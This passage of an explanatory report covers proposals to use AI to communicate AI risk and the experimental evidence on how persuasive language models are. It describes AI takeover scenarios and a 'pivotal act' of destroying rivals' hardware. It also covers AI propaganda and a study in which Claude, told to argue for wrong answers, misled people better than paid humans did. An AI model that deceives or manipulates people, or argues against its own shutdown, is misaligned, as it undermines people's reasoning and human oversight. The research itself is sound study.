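# AI systems that argue about AI risk: persuasion, manipulation and the line between them

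## Why would anyone use AI to communicate AI risk?

AI risk communication means telling the public or decision makers about possible harms from artificial intelligence, up to human extinction, so that they can judge and act. Examples include a scientist explaining to a parliamentary committee how an AI system might escape its test environment, and a parent warning a teenager about a chatbot's medical advice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also do this. They can answer questions and objections and argue a case at any hour, with many people at once. Some people who worry about advanced AI therefore propose using these systems to explain the risks, hoping that governments and companies that understand the danger will agree on precautions.

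Such a plan relies on persuasion, which is any attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. This includes rational persuasion, which works by reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject, as when a friend gets you to the dentist by showing you the X-ray. It also includes manipulation, which gets around or damages the listener's reasoning, as a friend might by making you feel guilty. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative.

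People who say that an AI system "can manipulate" may be referring to its capability, propensity or efficacy. Capability is what a model can do when someone instructs or trains it to. Propensity is how often it manipulates in given conditions, whether or not it works. Efficacy is how much its conduct changes what people believe or do. For example, a car dealer who can convincingly invent a rival buyer whenever the boss asks has the capability. If the dealer does this to one customer in twenty, that is the propensity. The efficacy is the extra money customers pay because of the invented buyer, which may be nothing if they have heard the story before.

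In the debate about how to build powerful AI safely, a bounded task is a job with a limited goal and a defined end, given to an AI system in place of open-ended goals. For a plumber, mending a tap is a bounded task, unlike keeping a house in perfect condition for ever.

### The pivotal act

The case for AI persuaders grew partly out of a debate about using force to stop dangerous AI. Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Some of them have argued that the first safe AGI should perform a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. The usual example was a swarm of tiny machines that melts the world's AI chips. Its defenders meant it to show how drastic the act would have to be, not as a working plan.

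Part of the appeal was the idea of a bounded task. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes an AGI that follows human orders one at a time, each of which it can complete with limited effort. Such a system could stop to ask its users what they meant. It would need only as much power as the job required, and describing how to do one job safely might be much easier than describing everything that people value. The alternative is a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. The entry suggests that choosing a task-directed system might only take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", but argues that such a system could still be powerful enough for a pivotal act. It also warns that whoever gives the orders faces temptation for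 as long as the system is in use.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch disputed an argument he had heard from dozens of people. Its first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care. Its second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. The argument concludes that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware. Critch accepted both premises but denied that the conclusion follows, because the group with the AGI does not have to do everything itself. Well before AGI, he argued, a company will probably have developed other surprising capabilities. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they can then help bring in regulation.

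Critch also thought a lab's intention to attack its rivals did harm long before anyone could act on it. The lab has to hire people who can accept that stance towards the rest of the world. Its rivals hear of the plan, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder. Critch did not object to humanity keeping some emergency means of disabling runaway AI hardware, but he objected to AI labs planning it. His follow-up two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommended changing course through many acts by many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but may involve less extreme risks.

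On Critch's view, then, a worried lab most needs other people's informed agreement. But he also counts some persuasion as forcible. His list of forcible methods includes hacking, tiny robots that wreck hardware, and "social sabotage", meaning automatically generated mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means. His test was whether a method violates private property or the norms of public communication. He did not spell out those norms, though the line between acceptable and forcible persuasion largely depends on them.

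### Would governments listen?

The most discussed reply came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who compared AI to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly in order to study them. Wentworth pointed out that the world had not banned this research, despite having plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, and asked why governments would do better on AI. If anything, he thought AI was a harder case for Critch's plan. Everyone knows what a plague looks like, but the central problems in AI are hard to notice, and AI has a giant economic incentive behind it that gain-of-function research lacks.

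Critch answered that Wentworth was weighing the act but ignoring the effects of intending it along the way. Wentworth granted that the intention causes trouble but said the question was which plan lowers the chance of extinction more. He put the odds of pulling off a unilateral act several orders of magnitude higher than those of a multilateral one, even after allowing for how others would react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as an extinction risk, told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be vastly simpler. About a year later, Wentworth reviewed his comment and marked himself down a little because governments had moved marginally closer to a ban on AI capabilities research than he had expected, though there was still no ban and none in prospect.

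Critch's post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter traced the disagreement over unilateral pivotal acts to different views about persuasion. People who think the United Nations or the major governments are open to persuasion generally do not want such acts. People who want them have mostly given up on persuading anyone, and telling them that the job belongs to the UN doesn't help if they have no way to make the UN care. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a group with unlimited power of either kind would not need the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both. An AI that persuades is an odd case because it turns technical ability into political ability.

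One participant suggested that a pivotal act need not anger governments or require an army, since AGI-driven propaganda might be enough. Another replied that a team with propaganda that strong would in effect have become a world government. Later in the thread, a commenter proposed a compromise in which a lab builds safe AGI, tries to convince governments to act, and keeps the unilateral option in reserve. Someone responded that such a lab would have to be extraordinarily persuasive, and that its options would range from ordinary lobbying and public argument, through various kinds of AI-assisted persuasion, to an AGI that secretly runs the world. At some point along that range, the lab's hold over the government becomes so strong that it is no longer clear what anyone has gained by avoiding force.

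Nobody in the exchange said where that point lies. The gain-of-function objection makes the question more pressing, because if demonstrations and good evidence do not move governments by themselves, people who have ruled out force will want a better persuader. Successful persuasion can also backfire. Others in the same circles have noted that a government convinced of AGI's power may decide to build it first and promise to be careful.

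### Advice that people could trust

In a milder version of the proposal, the AI system informs people but does not campaign. Lukas Finnveden (2024) argues in *Project ideas* that very few people want a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people intend, to seize power by violence. If that happens anyway, the most likely reason is that people underestimated the risk. Excellent and trusted analysis of how likely misalignment is would therefore remove a good part of the danger. Finnveden has since roughly estimated that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

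The argument depends on error being the main cause. Leaders who see the risk clearly might still race if they fear losing to a rival about as much as they fear the AI. Finnveden acknowledges this, and thinks such races are more likely between states than between companies within one state, because a worried government could stop the companies. He is fairly optimistic that states would also find a way out if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. That is a guess about politics, and Wentworth's example is some evidence against it.

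Finnveden argues that AI advice could have two advantages over advice from human experts. First, advanced AI would make careful investigation cheap, so people could have overwhelming evidence on questions where they now have competing opinions. Second, developers control what information a model is exposed to, which nobody can do with a human expert, so they can test it repeatedly on questions whose answers were not in its training data. A good record on those questions would be a reason to trust it on others. He adds that people may agree to trust a method before they know which side of a controversy it will support, but will be much less willing once they know.

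Yet the first danger Finnveden lists in the same essay is superhuman persuasion. A widely used model could learn from more conversations than any human has ever had, and people's beliefs might then depend less on what is true and more on what the model's controllers want.

Ben Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* extends the hopeful side of this argument. He imagines people everywhere consulting AI advisers that use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and that share enough of those methods for people and systems to rely on one another's reasoning. These advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems) if and only if it was dangerous. Each person would also know that everyone else was getting advice of similar quality. Goldhaber thinks this common knowledge could set off a cascade of public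 opposition stronger than any poll or petition.

Goldhaber sets a condition that many enthusiasts for AI risk chatbots would fail to meet. Nobody may build the advisers to advocate a particular policy, because fixing the answer in advance destroys trust in them, and with it the ability to coordinate. A chatbot built to win people over to caution is an advocate, even if its case is sound, so it can't claim the trust due to an impartial adviser. Goldhaber also worries that the advisers might flatter their users' existing beliefs, that AI companies have an incentive to tilt the advice against concerns about catastrophe, and that every group with an agenda will call its own system truthful.

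### What the public already thinks

Most adults in the United States, at least, are already concerned about AI risk. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed ten days earlier, 55% called a slowdown in AI development a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

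A persuader therefore has less to do than the strategic argument assumes, but the work that remains is harder. Part of the difficulty is political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Decision makers are another difficulty, since The Straits Times noted in September that little federal action had followed the public's worry. People may also distrust the messenger, because the most capable chatbots are made by AI companies, and the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

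### A machine that can win the argument

People who are still unconvinced about AI risk either have not heard the familiar arguments or were not persuaded by them. To change the mind of a sceptical minister, an AI system would have to work out what the minister believes, choose the argument most likely to persuade them, and have an answer ready for each objection. These skills are not specific to AI risk, so a system that could persuade the minister may also be able to win arguments on any other subject, including vaccines, elections and whether its operators should switch it off.

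Making the job a bounded task helps less than one might hope, because some communication goals have no clear end. Briefing a committee by Friday is bounded, but an AI trying to get the major governments to agree to a pause could always win over another doubter or make agreement more certain. Arbital's definition of a proper task requires that further effort not keep making the result look better. The entry also mentions designs that barely model human minds, but it is hard to see how such a system could argue with people.

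Finnveden has suggested comparing how good a model is at persuading people of true things with how good it is at persuading them of anything at all, which makes the worry easier to test. If a model can be much better at the first than the second, a lab could build an effective communicator of AI risk without building a general-purpose manipulator. If the two abilities rise together, a lab that trains a model to convince ministers about AI has also trained one that could convince them of something false. The ministers' protection then depends on the model's propensities and the restraint of the people who run it.

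## Are language models as persuasive as people?

Finnveden's comparison requires a way to measure persuasion, and so does the simpler question of whether a language model can argue as well as a person. In experiments up to early 2025, models and people were about equally persuasive on average. By 2026, the best models were clearly more persuasive in written conversation than people, even champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

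### How to measure a change of mind

In a typical experiment, each participant reads a statement, such as "Bus travel should be free for everyone", and rates how much they agree on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns people to groups at random. Some chat with an AI system that argues for free buses, others chat with a human who argues for the same thing, and a control group discusses something else, such as cooking. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

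Suppose all three groups start with an average of 50. After the conversations, the AI group averages 62, the human group 57 and the control group 52. Nobody in the control group heard a case for free buses, so its two-point rise must have another cause, such as time to think. Subtracting that rise leaves a persuasive effect of 10 percentage points for the AI system and 5 for the human persuaders. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement, on a 0 to 100 scale, between people who received the message and a control group.

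An average effect of 10 points might mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in eight moved 80 points and nobody else moved. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Some researchers count the people who change sides or take a piece of advice, but those counts aren't directly comparable with the point shifts in this example.

### GPT-4 in a ten-minute debate

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with human debaters. Each participant received a question about American politics or society, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to defend. They then debated it in writing for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education,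 employment and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to tailor its arguments. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people without such data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of people persuaded rises by less than 81.7%. Suppose that 40% of people who debate a human end up agreeing more with their opponent. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.7% gives 1.21, which means that 55% of people who debate GPT-4 would end up agreeing more with it.

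The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 participants and 600 debates. It puts the increase at 81.2%, with a wide margin of error from 26% to 161%. It also reports that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, which is the same result in another form (1.812 divided by 2.812). If each person who debated GPT-4 were paired with a similar person who debated a human, GPT-4 would have done better in 64.4% of the pairs that weren't ties.

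The 64% figure is not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed. Debating pushed people further towards the side they had to defend in every version of the experiment except when GPT-4 had personal data. GPT-4's lead was also less certain on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in an experiment of this size. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it. Salvi and colleagues at first concluded that personal data gave GPT-4 a real advantage over plain GPT-4, but in September they published an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The probability of seeing such a gap between the two versions by chance alone is 7%, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that tailoring helped,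 though it may have.

In hindsight, the length limit on GPT-4 also looks important. The instructions allowed it only one or two sentences in each stage of the debate, so it wrote less than its human opponents.

### Persuaders with money at stake

People who earn about three dollars to argue for a side picked at random may not try very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid human persuaders for success. (Other researchers often cite this study under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, one of its lead authors.)

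In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A fifth of them worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The persuader was told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

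Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The rates were close when that answer was right (88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for humans) and further apart when it was wrong (45.7% and 35.4%). People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 82.4% when Claude helped and 55.1% when it misled them.

Claude's lead over humans was about three times as large when it was misleading people. This may be partly because quiz takers already knew most of the answers, which left a helpful persuader little room to improve their scores. The result still shows that a model can persuade people away from correct answers better than a person with a financial incentive to do so. It reflects Claude's ability to mislead rather than its tendency to, since the instructions told Claude that it was playing a game with a consenting partner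 and that lying was part of the fun.

Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each one that followed, while human persuaders' performance stayed steady. Almost all of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. People followed Claude less after seeing through one of its false arguments, but seeing through a human's made no such difference.

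Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and found that it was clearly more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because it used the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of new ones. It is also easy to change people's minds in a quiz, because few of them have much invested in questions such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream*.

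### An average of seven studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons between models and people from seven studies, which had 17,422 participants in total and included the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz. The studies used different scales, so the meta-analysis converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 counts as small. The pooled g was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09, so on average there was no detectable difference between models and people.

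The gap between models and people varied across studies, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the twelve comparisons tested a single written message, so the model could not answer objections. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old, and the search for studies ended in May 2025.

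Hölbling and colleagues tried to work out which of these differences mattered. When they analysed model, topic and format together, conversations came out far more persuasive than single messages. But in the same analysis, the GPT-3 models came out more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They acknowledge that an analysis with so many factors and only twelve results can easily fit patterns that aren't there. The finding that models and people are equally persuasive is good evidence about early models, often tested in a format that didn't suit them, but weak evidence about newer ones.

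### Champions and canvassers

Most of the human persuaders in the earlier studies were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for stronger opponents. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They published the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey to the paper.

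In the first three experiments, listeners rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person. The control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told each model to rely on information, which had worked best in an earlier study of 19 models by some of the same people.

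The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was 132 crowd workers chosen to represent the British population. The second was roughly the best tenth of the 1,154 people who had tried to persuade strangers in a three-week tournament. The third was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for, and did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 past conversations. The best performer among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win £1,000.

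The AI systems beat every group. The table gives the results from Hackenburg and colleagues in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers estimated a separate effect for every layperson and debater, and even the highest was 4 points below the AI average. It was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received extra coaching. The AI systems also outperformed the humans on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Among listeners who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human groups.

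The lead was smaller among listeners who already leaned towards the policy, perhaps because they had less room to move. It was also smaller among those who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less. Both figures come from the general public, so they are only weak evidence of how a specialist or a well-briefed minister would respond.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the machine

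Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to improve by studying the AI system, as board game players have done with the computers that beat them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the system, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the system would have written in their place.

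The debaters applied the lesson and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which may be chance. The AI systems' effect was still 4.1 points larger.

In the first experiment, debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers later held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

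When the models had to write short messages slowly, they did about as well as very good, very well-prepared humans. This tie is some of the best evidence about what kind of advantage they have, because models that won through an uncanny understanding of people should have kept some of their lead. The result is still impressive, since the coached debaters were about twice as persuasive as the random laypeople, but it is within human range.

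The experiment's rules may also have slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send much more information in the same time.

### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won because they supplied more information. They measured this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for claim density, whether the persuader was a human or a machine made no clear difference.

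Accuracy seems to have mattered much less. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75% of the variation, so counting the false claims as well gave a better prediction. Listeners were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but listeners could hardly have told which kind they were talking to.

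The case for claim density is incomplete because Hackenburg and colleagues never varied the number of claims by itself. Slowing the AI systems reduced the number of claims but also shortened everything else they wrote. Even if the number of claims is what matters, the researchers can't say why. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. A long list might also just look like a strong case, so that the listener responds to the quantity of evidence without judging its quality.

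### Donations, and ten months later

Giving a rating takes little effort, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did with money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children over seven years. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

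Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Claude raised the share of people who gave anything and the amount that donors gave. People also rated it more empathetic than the canvassers. The stakes were small, and canvassers presumably don't usually raise money by typing to strangers in a paid survey.

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with their participants. Of those who had discussed a policy, 2,782 rated it again, between five and ten months after the conversation. In this group, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after talking to Claude about Save the Children, people received another £1 and were no more generous with it than anyone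 else.

About a seventh of the AI effect on attitudes remained, more than remained of the human effect. A 1.9-point effect from a single chat is not trivial if millions of people have one, but it would disappoint anyone hoping to change policy over several years. An effect that fades over months could still matter a great deal in the week before a vote.

More conversations might make the effect last, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians chat with the same model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The participants' conviction in their original views stayed largely stable. However, the experiment included no human persuaders, and the software encouraged participants to look for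 mistakes in the model's arguments, which may have made them harder to persuade.

### Against campaign advertisements

A political campaign choosing how to spend its money would compare a chatbot with an advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) makes this comparison in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second advertisement for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others discussed the policy with one of four models, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The share of people who supported the policy was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who watched the advertisement than in the control group, and 20.3 points higher among those who talked with a model.

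They planned the same comparison for an advertisement against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault showed viewers a blank page. They substituted a result from their earlier research, adjusted for differences between the participants. By this estimate, the advertisement shifted opinion by 5.9 points and the models by 13.6. The immigration result is the only direct comparison, but the minimum wage result points the same way. The earlier research, which used an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

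The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models and no advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the most people (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on both policies. Hardly any model declined the task, and Chen and colleagues mention a single conversation in which Claude refused to persuade and instead set out both sides.

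Chen and colleagues also tested whether information is what persuades, and their results make it seem less likely that higher claim density always makes models more persuasive. Telling the models to rely on facts and evidence did not make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok but made GPT-5 much less persuasive, reducing its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In an exploratory analysis, conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change opinions more. They rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting individual claims, so the two teams may have been measuring different things.

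In the first experiment, the median conversation ran to seven turns, and the chatbot wrote 614 words. Someone who has agreed to spend several minutes discussing tuition fees gives the subject far more attention than someone who watches a short video advertisement. An advertisement can also reach people who would never agree to the conversation, and a campaign needs to consider how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to conclude that campaigns should replace their advertisements with chatbots.

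### Which humans, and by what means?

Whether language models are as persuasive as people depends on which people they are compared with. In 2024, GPT-4 without personal data roughly matched crowd workers, but that was little evidence of how it would compare with lawyers or lobbyists. Hackenburg and colleagues have answered much of this objection, although they did not test experienced politicians, salespeople or negotiators. Their persuaders were also strangers who could only type, whereas decision makers often hear about a risk in person from an adviser they have known for years.

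A more basic limit is that a persuasive effect measures how much people were persuaded, not the methods used to persuade them. Suppose two persuaders each raise someone's support for an AI safety law from 40 to 55. One describes a real accident and admits that investigators are still unsure of the cause. The other makes up an accident, but would get the same score. In the quiz experiment, Claude could be honest on one question and lie on the next, and the researchers counted a success whenever the quiz taker chose the answer it argued for. They could tell honest persuasion from lying only because they had an answer key. There is no answer key for a question such as whether a government should restrict AI development.

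The scores also don't measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to persuade. In all of the contests with human persuaders, the researchers gave the model a side and told it to win. The results are about capability and efficacy, and a model that does very well on both could still have a low propensity to push its users towards any opinion.

Fact-checking the conversations shows part of how the models persuade, and it suggests a difficulty even for an honest persuader. Rational persuasion needs a listener who can inspect the reasons. A listener who receives 37 claims in about 14 minutes, while also reading and replying, could check any one of them but not all, and the evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that they would not know which ones to check.

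## What makes a model's arguments persuasive?

A model might be persuasive because it is large, was trained to persuade, has information about the listener, or can supply many facts. The cause matters as much as the size of the effect. A listener who changes their mind because of a relevant fact is responding to a reason, which may not be true of someone who gives in because a model has inferred what frightens them.

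*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to separate these causes. The study tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, using 707 political positions balanced between left and right. Participants rated a position, explained their view of it in writing, chatted about it with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, what extra training it had, which strategy it followed and whether it had the participant's personal data. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in percentage points.

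| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on information | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
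| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |

### Size and training

The training that companies give a model after its initial training seems to affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used in initial training. Among open models that they had given identical training in conversation, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points to persuasiveness. Among models that AI companies had trained in their own undisclosed ways, size made no clear difference. The GPT-4o of March 2025 was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. It also beat the GPT-4o of August 2024 by 3.5 points, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

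The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift the listener most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too similar to give the system much choice.

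The reward model's success gives little reason to expect that persuasion training will produce better arguments. It scores a reply only by its predicted effect on the listener, so a sound argument and a trick get the same score if they are predicted to be equally persuasive.

### Personal data and conversation

Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring messages to each person's weak points. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements written to suit people's personalities worked better than those that were not. But tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message, and Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute how much responses vary.

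In the 19-model study, the personal data always included the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. In later experiments it also included details such as age, gender and party. Using this data added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. But a model without a profile of someone can still tailor its replies to what they type, so the small effect of adding a profile doesn't show that responding to the individual adds little.

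Conversation helped more. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and a chat with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. (The 41% may be an error, since a gain of 2.9 points over the message's reported effect of 6.1 is 48%.) Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but their studies were smaller. A seven-turn chat also contains far more text than a 200-word message, which may account for part of its advantage.

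### Eight ways to argue

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions. The plainest told it to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each recommended a strategy:

- supplying facts and evidence
- telling stories
- appealing to the listener's moral values ("moral reframing")
- drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing ("deep canvassing")
- pointing out that other people agree
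- borrowing techniques from British parliamentary debates

The last instruction described all of these and let the model choose.

Facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Both techniques came from research on human campaigners and may suit humans better, perhaps because people doubt that a machine's sympathy is real.

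Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

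Even so, the number of claims can't fully explain the gain. Among open models, the reward model added only about 1.2 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for less than 0.4 of the 2.3 points the models gained. Most of the gain probably came from some other quality of the chosen replies, which we can't identify by counting claims.

Newer models may supply even more information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot given the same persuasion prompt argued for 60 of the same positions and made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, though the comparison was not controlled.

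### Taking the facts away

A correlation between claims and persuasion does not show what would happen if a model could not use facts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates during the campaigns for the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal and 2025 Polish presidential elections. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100.

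People who talked to opposing chatbots ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions, so it is not comparable with an effect measured against a control group. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, a 10-point gap would mean each moved people by about 5 points.

In Canada and Poland, some of the chatbots were instructed not to use facts and evidence, and they mostly told stories instead. The gap fell by 5.9 points in Canada, to 4.2, and by 7.7 points in Poland, to 2.2. In Poland, the researchers also tried removing personalisation, which reduced the gap by only 1.6 points. That reduction may be due to chance, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true reduction could be as large as 6 points.

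However, a referee objected, in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that the prompt banning facts also banned rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking. Lin and colleagues' analysis found that chatbots given this prompt asked fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer objections in advance. This is a serious problem for the theory that facts in particular made the chatbots persuasive. It matters less to whether the persuasion was rational, because answering an objection is also a way of giving reasons. The chatbots lost more than half of their influence when they had to rely on charm and anecdotes instead of arguments.

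The small American effect also fits an explanation based on information. Lin and colleagues suggest that voters had already heard so much about Donald Trump that new facts made little difference. When the researchers tested a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, people without extreme views ended up 22.7 points apart after talking to opposing chatbots. That group had only 193 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

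### The cost in accuracy

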